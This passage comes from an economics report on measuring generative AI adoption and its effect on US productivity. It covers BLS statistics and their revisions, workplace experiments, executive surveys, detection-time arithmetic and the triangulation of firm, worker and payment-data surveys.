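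Revenue is a much less accurate measure of new adoption, which it overstates. Anthropic's twelvefold growth is the extreme case, but even payments to AI businesses through Stripe grew by 103 percent, far more than any adoption rate. Revenue can also understate the amount of use, because a dollar bought about twice as many tokens at October's prices as at March's. It also leaves out what people get for free. Stanford HAI estimates that the US consumer surplus from generative AI grew by 54 percent in the year to early 2026.

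## Productivity statistics and workplace experiments

Payments and hours of use measure how much AI people buy and use, but not how much more they produce with it. The evidence on output seems contradictory. In workplace experiments, people with AI often get 15 to 30 percent more done. Yet nine in ten executives report no effect on their firm's productivity, and economists disagree about whether AI has affected the national statistics.

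### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

BLS calculates labor productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. If output rises from 100 to 103 and hours rise from 100 to 101, productivity rises by about 2 percent (103 ÷ 101 ≈ 1.02). The most widely quoted series covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government and most nonprofit organizations.

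Labor productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that neither labor nor capital explains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, use the standard formula:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about 0.3 in the United States. In growth rates, the formula becomes:

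growth of Y/L = α × growth of K/L + growth of A

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, hours by 0.5 percent and capital by 4.5 percent. Output per hour then grows by about 2.5 percent and capital per hour by about 4 percent. The growth in capital per hour, called capital deepening, accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of the growth in output per hour. The other 1.3 points are TFP growth.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) shows labor productivity growing faster than total factor productivity (TFP) since the surge in AI investment began. Its TFP series adjusts for how intensively firms use their staff and machines, because a busy year could otherwise look like technical progress.

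### The 2026 figures and their revisions

Labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew 4.9 percent and hours did not change. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) quotes an economist who credits investment in equipment and research, along with workers staying longer in their jobs and getting better at them.

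A month earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated the quarter's growth at 3.6 percent. The revision also raised the estimate of growth over the past year to 2.4 percent, from the 2.1 percent in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Changes of this size are normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects its second revision to fall between 1.0 point below and 1.3 points above the first estimate about 80 percent of the time. The third-quarter figure reached the top of that range with its first revision. Annual updates can change the previous five years of output data. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) find that revisions arriving years later have made the current productivity trend more uncertain.

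Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, explain why productivity has larger relative errors than output or employment. Output and hours usually rise together, so the difference between their growth rates is small, but their errors don't cancel. If output grows by 3 percent and hours by 2 percent, each with a standard error of 0.5 points, and the errors are unrelated, productivity grows by 1 percent with a standard error of 0.7 points.

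Averages over several years are more informative:

| Period | Productivity growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1995–2004 | Nearly 3.0% | Syverson |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Since mid-2022 | About 2.2% | Syverson |

Since late 2019, productivity has grown much faster than it did in the 2010s, though only slightly faster than its long-run average. Syverson (2026) doubts that AI started the acceleration, which began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when AI investment was still small. The pandemic recovery may be a better explanation, since it brought a wave of job changes and new businesses at about the same time. AI could still have contributed later.

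The San Francisco Fed economists used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy had entered a lasting period of high growth. For the fourth quarter of 2025, the estimate was 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on TFP.

### Comparing industries

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should be largest in the industries where people use it most. Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board divided industries into three groups by exposure to AI. The high-exposure group includes information, finance, and professional and business services, while the low-exposure group includes construction, hospitality, and transportation. Productivity grew faster in the more exposed industries, but the trend in each group stayed fairly steady. The economists concluded that gains on individual tasks did not seem to be adding up to aggregate gains.

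*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) uses BTOS adoption rates instead of exposure. An industry with adoption 10 percentage points higher had annual productivity growth about 2 points faster from late 2023 to mid-2025. Adoption explained 19 percent of the variation in this growth between industries, but less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. For example, manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturing used AI less.

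Syverson made a similar comparison with employment-weighted adoption rates and found a positive relationship too weak to rule out chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, where productivity accelerated sharply despite low adoption. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient observation from such a small set.

Davis makes the strongest claim that AI affects productivity, in *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*. Since the start of 2024, productivity has grown by 3.7 percent a year in the three US sectors most exposed to AI and 1.7 percent in the rest of the economy. The European Union as a whole shows no such pattern. Across countries, however, the link between exposure and productivity growth is stronger where people use Claude more, and the United States lies on that trend line.

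This is suggestive, but Davis acknowledges that it is a correlation. The 2-point gap between sectors is also less striking if exposed industries were already growing faster, as the Federal Reserve Board comparison implies. And the information sector includes companies that sell AI and cloud computing, whose output per hour can rise sharply even if their customers gain nothing.

SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* cites a St. Louis Fed analysis in which industries with 1 percentage point more time saved had 2.7 percentage points faster productivity growth, relative to their earlier trend. This looks too large to be a direct effect, because saving 1 percent of hours can directly raise output per hour by only about 1 percent. Either the time savings had large indirect benefits or the industries that saved more time were growing faster for other reasons.

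### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their firm's sales volume per employee over the past three years. In the United States, 91 percent reported no effect. The economists counted reported gains below 5 percent as 2.5 percent and larger gains as 7.5 percent, which put the average effect at roughly a quarter of a percent.

The high share of "no impact" answers doesn't rule out small gains, because an executive can hardly notice a half-percent gain at a firm whose sales vary by several percent a year. If every firm that answered "no impact" had gained 0.5 percent, the average gain across all surveyed firms would be about 0.7 percent. But the answers make gains of 5 percent or more at most firms very unlikely.

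Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 financial executives around the end of 2025 and measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways. They asked for the percentage changes in revenue and employment due to AI, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue, which implied a productivity gain of 0.6 percent for 2025. They also asked directly about output per worker, and the answers averaged about 1.7 percent at firms with fewer than 500 employees and 2.1 percent at larger ones.

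The economists think revenue lags behind real improvements, partly because staff are still learning and experimenting. The perceived gains for 2025 do match the implied gains that executives expected for 2026, about 1.8 percent, but both figures come from the same people. Executives may simply overestimate what AI does for their staff.

The two surveys also disagree with each other. When asked directly, financial executives reported a one-year gain at least six times as large as the three-year gain Yotzov and colleagues found. This may be partly because a worker can produce more documents or analyses, and so more "output", without increasing sales.

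Executives mostly describe AI's benefits as gains they expect in the future. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed study* that St. Louis Fed researchers examined about 490,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. About 95 percent of the sentences linking AI to productivity described expected gains. The American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25 percent over the next three years.

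### Workplace experiments

Experiments avoid these problems of judgment by comparing the work of people with and without AI. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, reports productivity gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments at real workplaces. Gains were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study how firms introduced AI on their own.

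The best-known early trials used models that are long out of date. In a 2023 experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and produced better work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. The least experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

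Cui and colleagues analyzed trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which together covered 4,867 programmers. Those given an AI code-completion tool finished 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Other trials found either no gain in output or a loss. In a 2025 study of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues randomly chose who received Microsoft's AI assistant. Those who used it spent two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no change in the amount or mix of tasks these workers did.

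The research organization METR ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet they believed afterward that it had made them 20 percent faster. Such a large misperception is a reason to doubt self-reported productivity gains, including those that executives report.

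METR began a larger trial later that year with newer tools. Programmers from the original group now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out a zero effect. Many participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too small. Better models therefore seem to have turned the slowdown into a speedup of uncertain size. Models have kept improving since, and Soto and colleagues note that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months.

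These percentages measure gains on particular tasks, not whole jobs. Over 70 percent of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed involved simple, well-defined tasks, and researchers tend to choose tasks for which AI looks useful. A 25 percent gain on tasks that take up 5 percent of a worker's week raises the worker's total output by little more than 1 percent.

### The gain to expect

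The same arithmetic gives the effect to expect in national productivity:

gain = share of hours assisted × time saved per assisted hour × share of saved time that becomes output

Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and use AI for five of those hours, and each hour with AI produces what would otherwise take 1.3 hours. They save 1.5 hours. If they spend all of that time on equally valuable work, output is 1.5 percent higher.

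For the first term, RPS respondents reported using AI for 6.3 percent of work hours in May 2026 and 5.3 percent in August. Executives report using it themselves for 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 percent of work hours. For the second term, workers' own estimates imply savings of 0.35 to 0.40 hours per assisted hour, above the 15 to 30 percent typical of field experiments. Nobody has measured the third term well, so the table uses an assumed range.

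| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours assisted | 4% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| Time saved per assisted hour | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Share of saved time that becomes output | Half | Three-quarters | All |
| **Total gain in output per hour** | **0.3%** | **1.0%** | **2.5%** |
| Gain per year, spread over four years | 0.08 points | 0.25 points | 0.63 points |

An earlier estimate falls within this range. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) calculated a national productivity gain of 1.1 percent for late 2024, when workers reported saving 1.4 percent of all hours. At the same ratio, the 2.1 percent of hours saved in August 2026 would imply a gain of about 1.7 percent. The inputs are rough, however. The St. Louis Fed article put the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in late 2024 between 1.3 and 5.4 percent.

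Productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent on 5.3 percent of work hours raise overall productivity by only 0.8 to 1.6 percent over several years, even if workers turn all the saved time into output. This explains most of the apparent conflict between the experiments and the national statistics.

### How long detection would take

To detect such a gain, an analyst has to distinguish it from the usual fluctuations in productivity growth. Suppose these have a standard deviation of σ points at an annual rate and are independent from quarter to quarter. The average over n quarters then has a standard error of σ/√n. For a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase of d points with the usual 5 percent test, the increase must be about 2.8 standard errors, so:

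n = (2.8σ/d)²

A σ of 2 is a reasonable assumption. Newsroom America lists the first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 as 1.4 percent, and growth in the following quarter was 3.5 points higher. With σ = 2, the high case in the table requires 79 quarters, or about 20 years. The middle case requires about 125 years and the low case about 1,400.

Those times are too long if fluctuations tend to reverse, as when BLS overstates output in one quarter and so understates growth in the next. If every fluctuation came from a temporary error of this kind in the level of productivity, the times would fall to about 2, 6 and 19 years. The actual times are somewhere between these two sets of estimates, so with four years of data only the high case might be detectable, and only under favorable assumptions.

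Both calculations assume that the analyst knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Average productivity growth fell from nearly 3 percent in 1995–2004 to 1.5 percent in the following cycle for reasons unrelated to generative AI. That drop is more than twice the yearly gain in the high case. More quarters of data can reduce the noise, but analysts would still have to estimate growth without AI.

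Flat productivity would therefore be very weak evidence against diffusion. AI could have spread to 40 percent of workers, each using it for a few hours a week, without visibly changing the national figures. Flat productivity would, however, count against the largest predicted effects. Yotzov and colleagues cite a forecast that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, an effect the slower method would detect in about three and a half years. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects up to 0.9 percentage points a year of TFP growth, which would take nearly ten years to detect if TFP were equally noisy.

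Productivity growth rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year after mid-2022. AI would account for about a tenth of that increase in the low case, a third in the middle case and nine-tenths in the high case, so the increase does not show that AI has spread widely.

### Four explanations for missing gains

Economists have offered several reasons why AI's benefits might be hard to find in the statistics, and some fit the evidence better than others.

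**Bottlenecks.** Suppose a team that releases ten software updates a week starts writing code 25 percent faster. If the one manager who approves releases can handle only ten a week, the team still releases ten. Lichtenberg gives the example of a meeting, which two people must still schedule and attend however quickly AI drafts their documents. If bottlenecks matter, gains should be smaller for the firm than for the task. Measured gains do shrink from controlled trials to field experiments to natural experiments, and the office workers who saved two hours on email did not measurably take on more tasks. This evidence supports the bottleneck explanation fairly strongly, although choosing tasks that suit AI for controlled trials would produce some of the same pattern.

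**The productivity J-curve.** Firms must train staff and redesign their work before they benefit from a new technology. Accountants count the cost of that effort but usually don't count the resulting know-how as output. Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million a year, and five of them spend a year reorganizing the firm around AI. Measured output falls 5 percent, to $9.5 million. The next year all 100 return to their usual work and produce $10.8 million. Measured productivity rises 14 percent that year, although it is only 8 percent above its original level. Syverson, who developed the idea with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, writes that the early understatement of productivity can last more than a decade.

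Goldschlag summarizes some direct evidence for this pattern, a study by McElheran and colleagues in which American manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity at first and improved later. But the typical firm now seems to be investing too little in AI to cause a large dip. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. If a worker produces $150,000 a year and the firm puts in five dollars of unrecorded effort for every dollar it spends on AI, $357 of spending would lower measured productivity by about 1.2 percent. A dip of that size could hide the middle case's gain, but not a transformation of the economy. The J-curve is also hard to disprove in its early years, because slow growth is equally consistent with a technology that doesn't work.

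Statisticians often estimate the output of a service by dividing revenue by a price index. Suppose a translation agency sells 1,000 pages at $50 each, then uses AI to produce 1,500 pages in the same hours and sells them at $30 each. Revenue falls from $50,000 to $45,000. A correct price index falls by 40 percent, so measured output rises by 50 percent. If the index misses the price cut, measured output falls by 10 percent. Better translations at an unchanged price would also go unmeasured.

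Soto and colleagues consider this a real problem in services, but the effect on national productivity is smaller than the example suggests. If another business buys the translations, statisticians understate both the agency's output and how much its customer bought. The customer's contribution then looks too large by the same amount, so the two errors cancel in GDP. Only sales to households, governments, investors and foreign buyers distort the total. Falling prices, which Lichtenberg suggests might erase real gains, don't do so if the price index records them correctly.

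**Use that yields little.** Workers may use AI for jobs that hardly matter, or spend the time they save on nothing productive. Surveys can't easily distinguish this from bottlenecks, since in both cases people save time but the firm sells no more. Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains at firms that invest in AI than at those that don't, but spending more was associated with only modest further gains. The experiments show that AI can help with the tasks people give it. The evidence better supports a version of this explanation in which most people still use AI for only a small part of their work. That is enough to explain a small national effect without the other three explanations.

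### The computer paradox

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had been buying computers for decades while productivity grew slowly. Growth then accelerated in the mid-1990s and stayed high until about 2004.

Economists resolved the paradox by measuring how much computing equipment businesses had and using the growth formula to estimate its contribution. In 1994, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel showed that computers made up only about 2 percent of business capital, too little to move national productivity much. That share grew as prices fell and firms bought more. By the early 2000s, researchers had distinguished between TFP gains in the technology industry, which came from making computers, and capital deepening at the firms that bought them. Baslandze and colleagues cite work showing that capital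 deepening and TFP contributed roughly equally to the boom.

AI today, like computers before the computer boom, is used for a small share of work. But most firms rent AI through subscriptions instead of owning the equipment, and a few technology companies own the data centers. As a result, capital deepening accounts for only about 15 percent of the productivity gain that financial executives expect from AI. A rise in productivity at those technology companies could look like the start of another computer boom before their customers had gained much.

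The boom was also hard to recognize as it happened. When the San Francisco Fed economists gave their model only the data through 1997, it showed that high growth was increasingly likely but not certain, with labor productivity providing a stronger signal than TFP. Economists at the time had even weaker evidence, because the model used figures that BLS and BEA had since revised.

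## Combining the measures, with United States figures

No accounting rule links a survey of firms to a survey of workers the way one links GDP to GDI. The two surveys can differ by 20 points and both be right, so balancing is of little use until someone has established what their figures have in common. Psychologists and epidemiologists have long faced this problem, and they address it through triangulation, which means checking one conclusion with several methods whose likely errors have different causes.

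### Separating the thing measured from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. In one early study they reexamined, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. Courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with honesty ratings, but at only 0.13 with the test's courtesy scores. The ratings apparently reflected a general opinion of each child more than any one trait.

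The method of measurement may also affect the data on AI tasks. Bick and colleagues found that the ten largest activities account for 46 to 61 percent of AI use in the companies' chat records, but only 22 percent in the RPS, the survey of workers. The three companies have different customers, but all classify conversations without knowing the user's job. An analyst with only the company datasets could easily mistake the concentration they share for a feature of how people use AI at work.

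*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets out conditions for combining evidence from different approaches. The approaches must address the same question, their main biases must be unrelated, and the researcher should state which way each bias probably runs. Agreement is most convincing when the biases run in opposite directions, because neither could then have produced it. Running several statistical methods on one dataset doesn't qualify as triangulation, since an error in the data affects them all. Reweighting the BTOS, the Census Bureau's survey of firms, is useful but isn't triangulation by this standard.

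Two measures that disagree can still give a range for the true value if they have opposite biases. In the BTOS, 41 percent of employment was at firms where workers used AI in their tasks. That is probably too low, because one respondent can't know what everyone at a firm does. Executives in the SBU put the share of employment at firms using large language models at 54 percent, which is probably too high if they count trivial uses or want to look modern. If both judgments are right, the true share is between 41 and 54 percent.

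In *Evidence triangulation in health research*, Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025) recommend identifying the main weakness of each approach and looking for evidence that doesn't share it. One of their tools is the negative control, a comparison in which a real effect is implausible. To check whether smoking in pregnancy makes children obese, researchers also look at the father's smoking, which has similar social causes but hardly affects the womb. A survey of AI use could include a question about a product that doesn't exist. If 4 percent of respondents said they used it at work, a similar share of the answers about real products would be suspect.

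### Which AI measures share errors

| Measures that seem to confirm each other | Error they may share |
|---|---|
| BTOS questions on business functions and on workers' tasks | The same respondents, from the one firm in ten that answers |
| RPS and other online surveys of workers | People who join online panels may use AI more than others |
| RPS and Census household survey on time saved | Nearly the same question, which most people answer by guessing |
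| Task shares from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Classifiers that don't know the user's job |
| Ramp's adoption rate and its figures for spending | One company's customers |
| SBU and other surveys of executives | Pressure to report AI use, and samples that may favor certain industries |

Independence is a matter of degree, as Campbell and Fiske put it, so agreement within a row is still some evidence. Comparing two online panels can at least reveal random error and careless data processing.

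The last row matters for a reconciliation that John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the BTOS supplement, proposed in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). He notes that a survey of about 750 chief financial officers found an adoption rate of 58 percent, while the SBU found nearly 80. When his team selected larger firms in AI-intensive industries from the BTOS, they found rates of 50 to 70 percent. He says the firms' sizes, industries and results were then very similar to those in the executive surveys.

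This is a reason to revise the earlier division of the gap between the BTOS and the SBU, which accounted for firm size and wording but not industry. Some of the apparent effect of wording may come from the SBU's mix of industries. But the SBU's 78 percent is supposed to describe all private employment, for which the BTOS gives 32 percent. If the SBU matches the BTOS only when the BTOS is limited to AI-intensive industries, the SBU's figure is too high for the country as a whole. If the SBU's industry mix is representative, the match is a coincidence. Publishing SBU rates by industry would help show which explanation is right.

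The BTOS and the RPS are probably the most independent pair of large surveys, because their respondents, questions and sampling lists all differ. Aruoba and colleagues chose a household survey to check GDP and GDI for much the same reason. The next table uses figures from Allen to compare the BTOS and the RPS by industry for late 2025. The manufacturing rates are calculated from the growth rates Allen gives.

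| Industry | Firms using AI (BTOS) | Workers using generative AI (RPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% | 1.9 |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% | 1.9 |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% | 2.1 |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% | 2.4 |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% | 3.7 |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 40% | 3.2 |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% | 2.6 |

The surveys give different adoption levels for every industry but rank the industries in almost the same order, with a correlation of about 0.9. Ramp's payment data also put information first and accommodation and food services last. It is hard to think of one error that would produce the same top and bottom in a government questionnaire, an online panel and a set of card payments, so those two positions are probably right.

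In manufacturing, however, the adoption rate is below the national average in the BTOS, about average in the RPS and above average in Ramp's data. One likely reason is that manufacturers who choose Ramp's software are not typical of the sector.

### Workers who use AI and firms where it is used

Some relations between measures of AI use must hold whatever the true numbers are. For example, the share of workers who use AI on the job can't exceed the share who work in workplaces where somebody uses it.

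The late-2025 figures break this rule. In the November RPS, 35.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the past week. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that reported using AI in any business function accounted for only 32 percent of employment that winter. If the standard error is 1 point for the RPS and 1.5 points for the BTOS, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, so chance alone could explain the 3.2-point excess.

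Better alignment makes the breach larger, however:

- **Period of use.** The BTOS asks about two weeks and the RPS figure covers one. A two-week figure for workers would be somewhere between 35.2 percent and the 40.7 percent who use generative AI for work at all.
- **Date.** The BTOS responses came in about six weeks later on average. The RPS weekly rate rose by 4 points between November and May, so six weeks would add about 1 point.
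- **Kind of AI.** The BTOS figure includes firms that use only other kinds of AI, such as machine learning. Removing them would lower the 32 percent.

Differences in coverage could have the opposite effect. The BTOS covers nonfarm businesses with employees and at least $1,000 in receipts, while the RPS also includes government employees, farm workers and self-employed people without staff. These groups make up roughly a fifth of workers. If the other workers stay within the 32 percent limit, at least 48 percent of this fifth would have to use generative AI every week to bring the overall rate to 35.2 percent (0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 48 = 35.2). That is possible but unlikely, because their rate of use would have to be one and a half times that of other workers.

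The limit is also too generous, because it assumes that every employee of an AI-using firm uses AI. Dividing 35.2 percent by each estimate of employment at such firms gives the share of their staff who would have to be weekly users:

| Firms where AI is in use, by estimate | Share of employment | Share of their staff using generative AI weekly |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, any business function | 32% | 110% |
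| BTOS, workers' tasks | 41% | 86% |
| SBU, large language models | 54% | 65% |
| SBU, any of seven technologies | 78% | 45% |

The BTOS question on business functions therefore doesn't measure whether anybody at a firm uses AI. According to Haltiwanger, firms know that some workers use AI for email and similar purposes, but don't report this as use by the business because they don't require it. The difference between use by workers and use by the business is conceptual, and the question about workers' tasks removes most of it.

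Even so, 86 percent is implausibly high. In Gallup's February 2026 survey, 28 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a week, and 41 percent said their organization had adopted it. If all of these frequent users worked at organizations that had adopted AI, they would make up 68 percent of the staff there. Including people who used AI only once in the past week would raise this figure, while excluding frequent users at other organizations would lower it. A share between 50 and 80 percent seems reasonable.

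If the true value is 65 percent, the middle of that range, at least one of the surveys must be far off. If the RPS is right, firms where workers use AI account for 54 percent of employment, and the BTOS figure is 13 points too low. If the BTOS is right, 27 percent of workers used generative AI in a given week, and the RPS figure is 8 points too high.

The relation can't show which survey is wrong, but other evidence suggests the error is mainly in the BTOS. The RPS agreed with an address-based survey on ChatGPT use in 2024, and the Census Bureau's own household survey gave a weekly rate similar to the RPS's in March 2026. If the RPS were off by 8 points, both of those surveys would have to be off by a similar amount, whereas the BTOS could be wrong just because respondents don't know what their colleagues do.

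European data suggest that both firm and worker surveys have such blind spots. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares the share of firms using AI with the share of workers using generative AI in 2024, by country and industry. In some cases, many firms but few workers reported use, probably because the AI ran in systems that staff never saw. In fewer cases, many workers but relatively few firms reported use, which is consistent with workers using chatbots informally. Slovenian firms adopted AI at about the same rate as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers used generative AI at roughly half the rate of workers in those countries. AI that workers don't see raises the firm rate without raising the worker rate, so it can hide a breach of the rule, and an economy can appear to satisfy the rule even when both surveys miss a lot of AI use.

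The gap between the firm and worker rates varies across American industries. The worker rate is 1.9 times the firm rate in information and 3.7 times in wholesale trade. Nationally, weighting the BTOS by employment multiplies its rate by 1.8, and a similar increase in each industry would nearly close the gap in information but not in wholesale trade. The wholesale figure is imprecise, since the RPS may have interviewed only about 100 people in that industry, but manufacturing shows a similar gap. Informal use could explain the difference between industries if wholesalers and manufacturers don't regard office chatbots as part of the business. Panel bias could also explain it if warehouse workers who answer online surveys are less typical of their occupation than programmers who answer them are of theirs.

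### Paying and using, receipts and spending

Firms that pay for AI can't outnumber firms that use it, except for a few with forgotten subscriptions. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the businesses in Ramp's index paid for AI, while the BTOS estimated that 24.6 percent of firms used it around the end of the month.

The Ramp and BTOS figures are compatible as counts of firms. Ramp's sample has about 85,000 businesses, so roughly 47,500 of them paid for AI. Haltiwanger puts the number of American firms at six million, which means about 1.5 million used AI by the BTOS definition. The 47,500 businesses in Ramp's sample could all be among those 1.5 million and would make up only 3 percent of them.

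The figures break the rule only if Ramp's rate applies to the whole country. Even the size-adjusted rate of about 51 percent would then mean 3.1 million paying firms, more than the 1.8 to 2.9 million (30 to 48 percent) that use AI by the broadest measure, which counts use by either the business or its workers.

This result means that the BTOS and the size-adjusted Ramp figures can't both accurately represent American firms. Firms that buy Ramp's software could be early adopters of AI, the BTOS could miss more use than the supplement suggests, or both. Comparing Ramp's records for a sample of its customers with the same firms' BTOS answers would separate these explanations. Goldschlag recommends that statistical agencies and AI companies share data on business customers in a similar way.

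The only true accounting identity in this field is that what American businesses pay AI companies must equal what those companies receive from American businesses. Nobody can check it yet because neither total exists. Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2025 is set to ask businesses about their spending on AI. In mid-2026 the latest published data from that survey were for 2023, so the 2025 figures may not appear until 2028.

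The receipts are just as incomplete. An analyst would have to separate each seller's American revenue from its foreign revenue, remove sales to households and avoid counting resold services twice. Once both totals are available, the analyst can apply the balancing methods of the national accounts directly.

### Comparing speeds

Conflicting growth rates are easier to reconcile than conflicting levels. In the year to September 2025, the BTOS rate rose by 68 percent, or 3.9 percentage points. In the year to November, the RPS rate for work rose by 31 percent, or 9.7 points. Firms seem to be adopting AI faster than workers when growth is measured in percent, but more slowly when it is measured in percentage points.

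A third option is the logit scale, which is the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users. A logistic S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent rises by the same amount every year on this scale.

Firms: ln(9.6 ÷ 90.4) − ln(5.7 ÷ 94.3) = −2.24 − (−2.80) = 0.56

Workers: ln(40.7 ÷ 59.3) − ln(31.0 ÷ 69.0) = −0.38 − (−0.80) = 0.42

| Series | Start | End | Growth | Points | Logit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
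| Firms, BTOS | 5.7% | 9.6% | 68% | 3.9 | 0.56 |
| Workers, for their jobs, RPS | 31.0% | 40.7% | 31% | 9.7 | 0.42 |
| Adults, outside work, RPS | 40.0% | 50.4% | 26% | 10.4 | 0.42 |

Most of the apparent conflict disappears. The two RPS gains match exactly, but they come from the same respondents, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The remaining difference of 0.14 between firms and workers is about twice its standard error, so it may be real.

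The difference between the workers' and firms' gains could also come from the choice of ceiling. Some jobs may never involve generative AI, so the long-run share of workers who use it may stay well below 100 percent. With a ceiling of K, the formula becomes ln(P ÷ (K − P)). A ceiling of 70 percent raises the workers' gain to 0.56, the same as the firms' gain with a ceiling of 100 percent. The firms' gain hardly depends on the ceiling, because the share of firms using AI, at 10 percent, is far below any plausible ceiling. Nobody knows the right ceiling for workers, so these data can't show which group is moving faster.

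Which scale is best also depends on how a measure errs. If a survey always counts half of all users, its percentage growth will be correct, but its logit gain will be too small when adoption is high. For example, if true adoption rises from 40 to 50 percent, the logit gain is 0.41, but the survey records a rise from 20 to 25 percent, a gain of 0.29. The logit gain is correct when the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) in a sample are a fixed multiple of the population's odds.

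Ramp's customers come close to that case. Their odds of paying for AI were 4.2 times the BTOS odds of using it in February 2026, when the rates were 48 and 18 percent, and 3.9 times in September. Dividing the odds from Ramp's October rate of 56.8 percent by 3.9 predicts a BTOS rate of 25.3 percent. The rate in the survey that ended on November 1 was 25.0 percent. One month is a weak test, and assuming no change from 24.6 percent would have been about as accurate. But if the ratio stays near four, Ramp's index could serve as an early indicator of the BTOS even though its customers are unrepresentative.

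The logit scale suits yes-or-no adoption rates that have a fixed definition and are well below their ceiling. It doesn't work for revenue or tokens, which have no ceiling of 100 percent, or across a series break such as the BTOS change of November 2025. It also can't reconcile the latest data, in which the RPS shows a fall in August 2026 and the BTOS shows a rise, because changing the scale can't turn a fall into a rise.

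### A combined estimate for one quantity

Least-squares balancing needs several estimates of the same target quantity. One that allows this is the share of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs in a given week in late December 2025. Four sources can provide an estimate after some conversion:

| Source | Published rate | Adjustment | Aligned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS, November 2025 | 35.2% | Add 1.0 for growth | 36.2% |
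| Census household survey, March 2026 | 38.5% | Subtract 1.7 for growth and 2.0 for other kinds of AI | 34.8% |
| Hartley and colleagues, December 2025 | 36% | Multiply by 0.865 to get weekly use | 31.1% |
| BTOS, workers' tasks, winter 2025–26 | 41% | Multiply by 0.65, the assumed share of staff using AI weekly | 26.7% |

The growth adjustments use the RPS trend. The 0.865 is the RPS ratio of weekly use to any use at work (35.2 ÷ 40.7). The 2.0 points for other kinds of AI and the 0.65 are judgments. The table omits Ramp's data and the AI companies' user counts and revenue because there is no known way to convert them into a share of workers.

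The published rates were within 6 points of each other, but the aligned rates span 9.5 points. Much of the original agreement was coincidental, because the published rates measured different things.

Balancing gives more weight to more reliable estimates, but nobody has measured the total error of any of these sources, so it is best to try three sets of assumptions. The first set uses a standard error of 4 points for all four estimates. The second uses 2 points for the RPS and the Census survey, 3 for Hartley and colleagues and 6 for the estimate from the BTOS. The third keeps those errors and adds one that all three worker surveys share, with a standard deviation of 4 points, because people who use AI may be more willing to answer any of them.

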